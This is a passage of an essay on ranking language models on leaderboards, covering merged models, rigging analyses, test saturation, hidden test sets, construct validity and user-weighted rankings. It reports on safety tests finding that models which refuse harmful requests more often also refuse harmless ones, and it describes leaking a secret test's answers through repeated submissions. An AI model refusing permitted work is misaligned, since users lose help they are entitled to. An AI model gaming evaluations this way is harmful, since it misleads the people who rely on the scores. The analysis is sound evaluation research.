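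Even honest merges made the leaderboard less useful to readers looking for a model. *Open Ko-LLM Leaderboard* (2024), which describes its Korean counterpart, warned that a flood of merges would have this effect, although merges made up only 0.64% of the 772 submissions there. Hugging Face asked people to label merges so that readers could filter them out. On version 2, a user complained in *merged models marked as non merged in the leaderboard* that some merges weren't labeled, and staff offered to flag any that users reported.

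Companies can also choose among versions of a model. They have tested unreleased models on Chatbot Arena, which ranks models by users' votes, and published only the best result. The blogger Willison calls this a classic example of gaming a leaderboard.

### How many tasks a cheat needs

A multi-task suite should be harder to game than a single test, because a developer has to raise several scores. The number depends on how the operator combines the scores. The table gives the full results of the rigging analysis by Gordienko and colleagues. Each result is the number of tasks that the developer of the median model would have to train on to reach first place.

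| Method of ranking | MMLU on HELM: 22 models, 57 subjects | BBH on the Open LLM Leaderboard: 4,507 models, 24 tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Plain mean | 16 (28%) | 13 (54%) |
| Median score | 23 (40%) | 12 (50%) |
| Pairwise majority | 29 (51%) | 12 (50%) |
| Mean win rate | 44.5 (78%) | 22 (92%) |

The mean win rate is the most resistant to training for the test, as a hypothetical example using average scores shows. Suppose a model averages 60% over 57 subjects and the leader averages 75%, so the model is 15 × 57 = 855 points behind in total. If the model scores 40% on its weakest subjects, memorising the answers to one of them gains 60 points, and memorising 15 is enough to overtake the leader.

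The same 22 models can also be ranked by wins. If the leader beats 19 of the other 21 models on every subject and the cheat beats 10, the cheat trails by 9 × 57 = 513 wins. Taking first place on a subject gives the cheat 11 more wins and takes one from the leader, which closes the gap by only 12, however low the cheat's score on that subject was before. The cheat therefore needs to take first place on 43 subjects to overtake the leader.

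Gordienko and colleagues assume the best case for cheating, in which training on a task raises a model's score on it to 100% without changing its other scores or those of its rivals. In practice, leaked questions may help only partly and can damage other abilities. BART scored close to 100% on several of its scenarios but did very badly on the one it hadn't seen, which shows that the other scores don't always stay the same. Real developers would therefore often need to train on more tasks than the table suggests.

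The table describes a typical model, but the models most likely to cheat their way to first place are already close to it. Under the plain mean, 7 of the 22 models on MMLU could reach first place by cheating on ten subjects or fewer. Under the mean win rate, only 2 could, and one of those was already in first place. For BBH, the shares were 19% under the plain mean and 3% under the mean win rate.

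The count also treats training on each task as a separate effort. All 57 MMLU subjects are in one public dataset, so a developer willing to train on 16 of them could as easily train on all of them. Cheating on more subjects takes a little more work and is perhaps easier to detect, but needing more of them would be a much better safeguard in a suite whose tests come from different sources and are partly secret.

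Gordienko and colleagues also prove that finding the cheapest set of tasks is NP-hard under the mean win rate and the equivalent Borda count. The proof treats tasks as voters and training on a task as a bribe that moves one candidate up that voter's list. NP-hard means that, as far as anyone knows, no method solves every possible case quickly. This offers little protection, for several reasons:

- It concerns the worst case, and real score tables are small enough for ordinary software to solve exactly. Gordienko and colleagues did so for all 4,507 models.
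- A cheat doesn't need the cheapest set. If all tasks cost the same, a fast method finds one with at most one and a half times the minimum number of tasks, plus one. If six tasks would be enough, it finds a set of at most ten.
- A developer who trains on everything has no problem to solve.

### Saturation and the change of June 2024

Tests also become less useful for ranking models even when nobody cheats. Suppose all the leading models get the same 930 questions right on a test of 1,000. Only the other 70 affect their order. If the answer key is wrong on 30 of those, a model can score on those 30 only by giving the same wrong answer as the key. As a test saturates, its ranking depends more on errors in the key and on luck.

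Latent Space's *benchmarks 201*, the page for an interview with the Open LLM Leaderboard's lead maintainer, puts the natural limit on test scores at about 90% and suggests that models above it are probably memorising. That is too strict as a general rule, since the limit depends on how many mistakes a test contains. But a score well above what entirely correct answers would earn is a good reason for suspicion.

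In June 2024, Hugging Face replaced all of the tests on its Open LLM Leaderboard, citing saturation, contamination and errors. More than two million people had visited the leaderboard in ten months, which gave anyone promoting a model a reason to aim for a high rank.

The harder tests spread out the leading models' scores again. Qwen2-72B-Instruct led version 2 with 43.02, followed by Llama-3-70B-Instruct with 36.67, on the scale where guessing scores 0. Hugging Face had previously tested models in the order they were submitted, and some people submitted many variants at once. It now let users vote on which models to test first, and staff kept a list of recommended models so that readers could find the widely used ones among the experiments.

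Harder tests solve saturation only for a while. Most models did little better than guessing on GPQA in 2024, but by September 2026 it was too easy for the Artificial Analysis index. Indices with version numbers routinely change their tests, which makes scores from different versions harder to compare.

### Hidden and renewed questions

Keeping the questions secret is the most direct defence against contamination. It proved useful in a 2023 competition that gave entrants 24 hours to fine-tune a model on a single graphics processor. Entrants could practise on public tasks before the organisers tested their models on hidden ones. According to *NeurIPS 2023 LLM Efficiency Fine-tuning Competition* (2025), a common failure was tuning a model so closely to the public tasks that it did no better than chance on some of the hidden ones.

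When a test's questions are secret, readers can't look for wrong answers in the key, as they did with MMLU, and have to trust the operator. Testing a commercial model still usually means sending the questions to its developer's servers. Secrecy also doesn't stop developers from training models on the same form of question, since they can learn the format from a few published examples.

A hidden test can also leak through its scores. Suppose a developer submits 100 sheets of random answers to a secret test of 1,000 questions with two options each. The developer reverses every answer on the sheets that scored below 50%, then takes the majority answer to each question. The result should score about 60%, even though the developer used no knowledge of the subject. *BAITBENCH* lists this kind of repeated querying among the ways test information reaches a model. An operator can block it by limiting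 submissions or rounding the published scores.

Hasan and colleagues recommend combining public tests with private or regularly changing ones. Unlike secret questions, new ones can't have been in the training data of a model released before they were written, and the operator can publish each old set for inspection. But somebody has to keep writing questions, and each set has to be about as hard as the last, because every model will seem to have improved if a new set is slightly easier.

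### The end of the Open LLM Leaderboard

Version 2 lasted nine months. In the March 2025 post announcing its retirement, burtenshaw listed alternative leaderboards, including Chatbot Arena, the OpenVLM Leaderboard and GAIA, which tests agents. The post describes this arrangement, in which "we share the load", as more sustainable than relying on one company to evaluate every model. The correction of the mathematics scores a month earlier had shown how much work evaluation involved.

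One user replied angrily that the leaderboard had only needed new tests every few months. The user said the alternatives mostly listed the big providers' own models, so people who trained models themselves had lost the place where they could compare their work with everyone else's. The complaint has some merit because these people, although they had filled the leaderboard with merges, were the least able to pay for comparable tests themselves.

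## Whether one ranking tells users what they need

A ranking can lead a particular user to the wrong model even if no model was trained on the test questions, the suite has thousands of questions, and the operator combines the scores sensibly. That user may care about different things from the operator, or need work that no test in the suite covers. A test may also measure something other than what its name suggests, and good test results may not carry over to real work.

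### Users want different things

In the invented table of three models, Model A is best for someone who needs mathematics, B for someone who needs the quiz and C for someone who needs translation. Whichever model the operator puts first, two of these three people would do better with another one. In HEIM, too, no model led on every aspect, so the top-ranked model would not be the best choice for every user.

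*Utility is in the Eye of the User* (Ethayarajh and Jurafsky, 2020) applies the economic concept of utility, the benefit a person gets from a product, to leaderboards. A language model's utility depends on its accuracy, size, speed, energy use and fairness, and people weigh these differently. A leaderboard that ranks by accuracy alone ignores the cost of running a model. GPT-3, for example, had the best results on several tasks in 2020, but it was too large for most researchers to reproduce and OpenAI restricted access to it, so it had no utility for people who couldn't use it.

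Ethayarajh and Jurafsky also note that leaderboards can fail to reward useful models. Suppose a very simple model scores 78% on a task, an older neural network 81% and a huge new model 92%. A small, fast model that scored 85% would suit many people, but it would fall far short of first place, so the leaderboard gives developers little reason to build it.

They concede that developers still build more efficient models because people want them. DistilBERT, a compressed version of Google's BERT, was 40% smaller and 60% faster and kept 97% of BERT's language understanding. Their argument is therefore more convincing about what a reader can learn from the ranking than about what developers build.

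In *Personalized Benchmarking*, Gârbacea, Wang and Tan (2026) ranked models separately for each of 115 people who had voted at least 25 times on Chatbot Arena. The average correlation between these individual rankings and the overall ranking was 0.43 using Elo ratings, but only 0.04 using the Bradley-Terry method, which finds the set of strengths that best explains all the votes at once. They conclude that the overall ranking is a poor guide for most people.

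These figures probably exaggerate the disagreement a lot. Someone who cast 25 votes saw each of the 20 models only two or three times on average. A ranking based on so few contests would differ from the overall one even for a person with average tastes. The same votes also gave very different answers under the two methods, as one would expect if the individual rankings were mostly noise.

Pooling the votes by topic gives firmer evidence. Jung, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Who Defines "Best"?*, analysed 135,634 votes on 53 models, which Chatbot Arena (by then called LMArena) collected between April and July 2025. They sorted the prompts into 400 narrow topics and 53 broader categories, and compared the ranking in each category with the overall one:

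| Category | Correlation with the overall ranking |
|---|---|
| Home maintenance | over 0.93 |
| Servers and storage | over 0.93 |
| Simple queries and quick facts | 0.76 |
| Building web pages | 0.70 |
| Data processing and analysis | 0.60 |

None of the eight Claude models was in the overall top 20, but three were in the top five for data processing. MiniMax-M1 was 19th overall and first in mathematics. The overall ranking was a fairly bad guide for someone who needed help with a messy spreadsheet, though it was a good one for fixing a leaking tap.

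### No list of tasks covers general ability

In *AI and the Everything in the Whole Wide World Benchmark*, Raji, Bender and colleagues (2021) argue that a test can't stand for "language understanding" as a whole, because any test consists of particular data that particular people chose. Adding more tasks doesn't fix this. They compare tests of general ability to a museum that Grover visits in a 1974 Sesame Street book. The museum claims to hold everything in the whole wide world, but its door marked "Everything Else" leads outside.

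Their main examples are GLUE, SuperGLUE and ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. They would expect a test of general language understanding to start from a theory of the skills involved, but they found that GLUE was a collection of tasks that researchers happened to consider interesting, filtered for practical matters such as licences and data formats. It had nothing on pragmatics, the study of what a speaker means beyond the literal words. ImageNet's coverage was also uneven. In its 2011 version, 45% of the pictures came from the United States and about 1% each from China and India.

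Raji and colleagues object mostly to the claims people make based on such tests. In January 2021, Microsoft said that its DeBERTa model had passed human performance on SuperGLUE, and called this "an important milestone toward general AI". SuperGLUE has only eight tasks, all in English, which isn't enough to support that claim.

They also quote the computer scientist Kiri Wagstaff on what an average over tasks leaves out. An accuracy of 80% may be good enough for telling species of iris apart, but somebody deciding whether to eat a wild mushroom would want 99% or more. Both accuracies are on the same scale, but averaging them hides how differently they should be read.

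The argument is convincing against grand claims but weaker against rankings. A suite that doesn't contain everything can still help a buyer if it predicts which model will do better on other work, and the strong common factor in models' scores suggests that it often can. Raji and colleagues don't deny that benchmarks are useful, but they want tests of specific, well-defined jobs, along with other methods such as studying a model's errors and deliberately trying to make it fail.

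Such predictions are least reliable for work unlike anything in the suite, and readers can only tell whether their work is covered if the operator says what is missing. HELM published a long list of its own gaps in 2022. A name like "Intelligence Index" makes it easier to forget that a suite has gaps.

### Tests that may not measure what they name

Construct validity is the degree to which a test measures the ability its makers say it measures. For instance, a reasoning test has low construct validity if a model can pass it by remembering facts.

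Bean, Kearns and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring what Matters*, reviewed how the designers of language-model tests deal with this. They searched the titles and abstracts of 46,114 papers from six leading conferences for "benchmark" together with "LLM" or "language model", which left 2,189. They used GPT-4o mini to narrow these to 522. Then 29 experts read them, kept the 445 that introduced a new or substantially changed test, and answered a fixed set of questions about each.

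| What the paper does | Share of the 445 papers |
|---|---|
| Defines the ability it tests | 78.2% |
| Gives evidence that the test measures that ability | 53.4% |
| Compares the test with others of similar abilities | 35.2% |
| Uses error estimates or statistical tests to compare models | 16.0% |
| Takes its questions only from data that was easy to get | 12.3% |
| Uses complete real-world tasks | under 10% |

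Nearly half of the definitions were contested, such as "harmlessness", which people understand differently. About a fifth of the tests required answers in a structured format such as computer-readable data, so they partly tested formatting. Bean and colleagues also warn about borrowed questions, such as those from AIME, a mathematics competition that doesn't allow calculators. Its questions use numbers that keep the arithmetic easy, so a high score doesn't show that a model can handle awkward numbers.

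The percentages are rough, because two experts who reviewed the same paper agreed only moderately. They also cover all the tests that reached a conference, while a suite's operator can choose the better ones. But operators have usually chosen tests for difficulty, clean data and popularity, and none of these guarantees that a test measures the ability it is named after.

Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026), in *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, ran 53 models on 56 tests and labelled each test with the ability or behaviour it is meant to measure, such as reasoning, knowledge, bias or refusal. Two tests of the same thing should rank the models similarly, and more similarly than two tests of different things do. They excluded eight tests that barely separated the models or had formatting problems, and compared the other 48.

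Safety tests with the same label often ranked models differently. Within bias, refusal and unsafe-content detection, many correlations between tests were close to zero or negative, so two bias tests could put the same models in unrelated orders. Capability tests correlated much more strongly, but a reasoning test correlated about as strongly with a knowledge test as with another reasoning test.

Tests marked by a model judge tended to rank models alike, whatever they were meant to measure. Among the tests of reasoning, comprehension and refusal, two tests agreed more closely if they shared a label or a format (such as multiple choice), and format was the stronger predictor.

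The bias test BBQ shows how a single test can mislead. One of its questions reads "Maria and John often go to the gym together. Who is strong?", and the right answer is that this can't be determined from the text. A model might answer "John" because it is biased or because it reasons badly. Desai and colleagues found that ranking models by BBQ accuracy gave results closer to the rankings from reasoning tests than to those from other bias tests. BBQ accuracy is often the only bias result that companies publish with a new commercial model.

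Low agreement doesn't prove that the safety tests are bad, since "bias" may cover several unrelated things, but it does affect which scores an operator can sensibly average. A single capability ranking can merge reasoning and knowledge scores and lose little information about the order of the models. In safety, however, models that were better at refusing harmful requests tended to be worse at answering harmless ones that looked suspicious. A model that scores 95 on the first and 15 on the second has the same average, 55, as a model with the reverse scores, although the first model refuses far too much and the other far too little.

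### How well rankings predict results in use

A buyer would most like to know whether the models that rank highest on a suite also perform best in real work. Few studies have measured this directly. In medicine, *Aligning Language Model Benchmarks with Pairwise Preferences* (2026) cites a finding by Alaa and colleagues that scores on MedQA, the licensing-exam test in HELM Lite, correlate only weakly with clinical performance.

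*Copilot Arena* (2025) ranked ten models by which code suggestions programmers preferred while they worked. Most of the other evidence compares suites with people's votes or with one another. *TRUEBench* (2025) tests models as workplace assistants, and *MMMG* (2025) compares automated tests of image generation with people's votes on the images.

| Ranking | Compared with | Models | Rank correlation |
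|---|---|---|---|
| Workplace assistance | GPQA and MMLU-Pro | 24 or 31 | over 0.9 |
| Workplace assistance | Chatbot Arena | 24 or 31 | 0.74 |
| Programmers' choices at work | Chatbot Arena, coding votes | up to 10 | 0.62 |
| Programmers' choices at work | Chatbot Arena, all votes | up to 10 | 0.48 |
| Programmers' choices at work | Most fixed tests | 8 to 10 | 0.1 or less |
| Best automated image test | Chatbot Arena, image votes | 9 | 0.56 |

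The programming result is the most worrying, because the fixed tests barely predicted which model programmers would prefer, even though two of the tests were made specifically for code. But with ten models or fewer, a couple of unusual ones can change the correlation a great deal. The high correlations also need careful interpretation, since a correlation over 31 models can be high even if the two rankings differ on the top models.

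Rankings by model judges only partly match those based on users' votes. In *Mediocrity is the key for LLM as a Judge Anchor Selection* (2026), they had an average Kendall's tau of 0.48 with Chatbot Arena, equivalent to agreeing on about 74% of pairs. *Language Equality has a Price* (2026) ranked models on long conversations in European languages. For the five models with enough published results, its order matched Chatbot Arena's on eight of the ten pairs, GPQA's on seven, and that of BrowseComp, a test of web research, on only five. Five models are too few to show much, but a web research score would be a poor basis for choosing a model for a Maltese chatbot.

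Votes are also an imperfect standard. Jung and colleagues examined 2,143 contests on mathematics problems with definite answers, using two language models to check the replies. When one reply was right and the other wrong, voters picked the right one only 74% of the time. Voters also named a winner for 79% of the more than 1,000 prompts that were just greetings, such as "hi there". When a suite disagrees with the votes, the suite may be the better guide to accuracy.

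Patel, El Maghraoui and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Static Leaderboards*, ask whether a ranking stays the same when the questions change. They cite a competition in which 149 teams built agents for maintaining industrial equipment, with a public leaderboard and a hidden final test. On planning, the public and hidden rankings of 20 teams had a correlation of 0.69. On carrying out the work, the correlation for 13 teams was −0.13, with a 95% interval from −0.64 to 0.45, which is consistent with anything from a strong reversal to moderate agreement.

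In a related test, agents passed 84.1% of tasks about bearings but 42.7% of those about motors. Rewording requests in the vague way operators talk cut the pass rate from 80.6% to 48.6%. These differences don't necessarily change how the agents rank, because all of them may do worse on motors and vague requests.

Patel and colleagues propose ranking agents by a score that rewards a high average and penalises a rank that changes with the tasks. They haven't yet fitted the score's weights or tested it. They also acknowledge that they have no data from real deployments, such as how often operators overrule an agent, so even this score would predict results on other tests rather than performance in deployment.

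### The case for one number

A single ranking takes seconds to read. A small company that wants a model for answering emails won't study nine tests and decide how much each should count, but it can pick three models from near the top and try them. Since it tries all three, it hardly matters whether the best one for the job is ranked first or third.

A fixed suite also makes it harder for developers to choose flattering results. Ma, Ethayarajh and colleagues (2021), in *Dynaboard*, describe a platform that runs the same copy of each model on every dataset, so a developer can't report one version's result on one test and another version's on the next. If the operator also fixes the formula in advance, the developer can't choose which tests count. (It can still choose which version to submit.)

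Different rankings often agree, at least roughly. *On Evaluating LLM Alignment by Evaluating LLMs as Judges* (2025) compared 23 models on ten tests. Gemini 2.0 Flash, the highest-ranked of these models on Chatbot Arena, was in the top three on eight of the tests. Even Patel and colleagues accept that an aggregate score usefully summarizes a model, but they object to assuming that models will rank in the same order elsewhere.

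Even a mediocre single ranking is probably also better than what users might otherwise rely on. When Jung and colleagues interviewed people who work with AI, several had firm views on which model was best, based on their own experience or on what they had read online.

### Letting users set the weights

Ethayarajh and Jurafsky suggested that leaderboards publish each model's costs and let readers choose how much every measure counts. Dynaboard put this into practice with a score called the Dynascore. The difficulty is that accuracy, speed and memory have different units, so the software first converts everything into points of accuracy:

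- It turns each measure into one where more is better. Memory used becomes memory saved, out of a maximum of 16 gigabytes.
- It sorts the models by accuracy, takes each neighbouring pair, and divides the difference in memory by the difference in accuracy, ignoring the sign.
- It averages these ratios to get an exchange rate. If the rate is half a gigabyte per point, each gigabyte saved is worth two points.
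- It takes a weighted average of the converted measures. By default, accuracy gets half the weight, and speed, memory, fairness and robustness get an eighth each.

The table gives results for judging whether a text is positive or negative. In the last column, a user has moved weight from accuracy to speed and memory.

| Model | Accuracy | Texts per second | Memory (GB) | Default score | Score with the user's weights |
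|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa | 76.07 | 7.50 | 4.80 | 71.31 | 31.10 |
| RoBERTa | 73.74 | 8.95 | 4.14 | 70.11 | 30.80 |
| ALBERT | 70.61 | 10.24 | 2.04 | 68.73 | 30.38 |
| FastText | 53.32 | 32.54 | 1.69 | 57.39 | 30.54 |

FastText, a small and much older model, rises from last to third among the seven entries. DeBERTa stays first under both sets of weights, and the default order was close to SuperGLUE's, so the extra measures would have made little difference for many users.

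The default weights also put a program that always gave the most common answer ahead of FastText, with a score of 57.94, although it was right far less often. Its answer never changed, so it counted as perfectly fair and robust. The exchange rates are questionable too, because they reflect the differences among the models on the list rather than how much accuracy any user would give up to save a gigabyte of memory, and they shift when the operator adds a model. Ma and colleagues offer them only as a starting point and decline to combine different tasks into one score.

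Jung and colleagues built a similar tool for Chatbot Arena's votes. Users choose the topics that matter to them, remove subtopics and double the weight of important ones, and the ranking updates as they do. They can also read the prompts behind each result. Ten people with experience of AI tried it in 45-minute sessions, each choosing among ten models for a particular purpose. One had believed Claude Opus was the best model but found Gemini Pro ahead on the chosen topics. Another saw that Kimi had won every contest in one category but ignored the result because it was based on so few votes.

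The interviews show that people can use such a tool and like it, but not that anyone ended up with a better model, which would require tracking how the chosen models perform in use. Jung and colleagues add that users may set weights based on narrow aims or a poor understanding of their own needs. Letting users set the weights also gives developers a new way to choose flattering results. Rofin and colleagues found that 10 of SuperGLUE's 22 systems could each rank first under some choice of weights, so the developers of any of those 10 could advertise their system as the best for users with certain priorities.

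Software could also infer the weights. *Aligning Language Model Benchmarks with Pairwise Preferences* describes learning a weight for each question so that the resulting ranking matches people's preferences. This saves users from choosing weights themselves, but it again produces a single ranking, which reflects the voters' tastes. Ethayarajh and Jurafsky suggested inferring preferences from which models people use, though they noted that usage figures were rarely public. Some figures are now available. *Strategic Competition and Convergence in LLM Leaderboards* (2026) uses data from OpenRouter, a service that gives access to many companies' models, and matches 213 of its 408 models to Chatbot Arena ratings. Usage also depends on price and habit, so it isn't a clean measure of preference.

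### Showing abilities and costs separately

An operator can avoid choosing weights by publishing a score for each ability, as Artificial Analysis and Epoch AI do alongside their overall indexes. Desai and colleagues' results suggest which abilities are worth scoring on their own. Separate scores for reasoning and knowledge would mostly repeat each other, but separate scores for refusing harmful requests and answering harmless ones would be very useful to a buyer.

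The profile should also include response time and token use. Patel and colleagues describe two ways for an agent to look up technical information. A single search gave 50% to 68% accuracy in 9 to 20 seconds. A search in several steps gave about 90% accuracy but took around two minutes and used 4.5 to 10 times as many tokens. A technician beside a stopped machine might want the faster method, while an engineer writing a report overnight would want the more accurate one.

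A chart of score against cost makes such choices easier. The useful models are those on the Pareto frontier, meaning no other model matches them on both score and cost and beats them on at least one. Suppose a thousand answers cost $10 from Model A, $12 from B and $2 from C. By plain mean, A scores 50.0, B 49.0 and C 48.3, so B is off the frontier because A is both better and cheaper. On the quiz alone, B scores 80, C 70 and A 60. A is then off the frontier because C is better and cheaper, and B is the best choice for anyone willing to pay for it. A user who relies on a chart of average scores could therefore rule out the model they need.

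According to *Visual Generation in the New Era* (2026), Artificial Analysis publishes the cost of 1,000 images next to each model's rating on its image leaderboard. *Moving Beyond Downstream Task Accuracy for Information Retrieval Benchmarking* (2022) lists two simpler options for ranking search systems. An operator can set a maximum cost and rank the systems within it by accuracy, or set a minimum accuracy and rank the systems that meet it by cost. Many buyers already have a budget or a required standard, so these options may be easier to use than weights.

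Patel and colleagues would keep a short headline ranking and put a cost chart, detailed scores and confidence intervals beneath it. That seems a sensible compromise, although many readers will probably read only the ranking.

### One list for groups that disagree

In *Pluralistic Leaderboards*, Haghtalab, Procaccia and colleagues (2026) keep a single list but try to give every large group of users something good near the top. Suppose six models are numbered 1 to 6, and 60% of users prefer them in that order while the other 40% prefer the reverse order. The lower-numbered model wins every head-to-head contest by 60 to 40, so the Bradley-Terry method ranks them from 1 to 6. Someone who tries the top three gets models 1, 2 and 3, the three that 40% of users like least.

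Their remedy uses a condition called local stability. A list of the top k models is stable if, for every model outside the list, no more than 1/k of users prefer it to all k models on the list. Here 40% of users prefer model 6 to all of the top three, which is over the limit of one third, so the list is not stable. Moving model 6 up to third place makes it stable.

An operator can't detect this problem from vote totals. Haghtalab and colleagues construct a second population that produces the same result in every head-to-head contest, but in which everyone's favourite is model 1, 2 or 3. To tell the two populations apart, an operator needs several votes from each person. Their method therefore chooses which pairs to show each user and builds the list in rounds. Each round searches for models that suit the people served badly by the earlier choices.

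The mathematical guarantee is weak for short lists. It allows the share of dissatisfied users to reach about 16 times the limit, which exceeds 100% for a top ten. The new method did better in simulations by Haghtalab and colleagues, in which users' tastes clustered around the rankings in Chatbot Arena's 20 largest prompt categories. Both versions of the method met the condition at every list length. The Bradley-Terry ranking of the top 20 models violated it only for the top four and top five, and only when users within a category had fairly similar tastes.

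The existing ranking failed in a few places, at least with simulated users. Operators can't apply the new method to votes they already have, because it must choose the pairs as people vote. It also doesn't label each model with the group of users it suits, so a user would still have to try several models.
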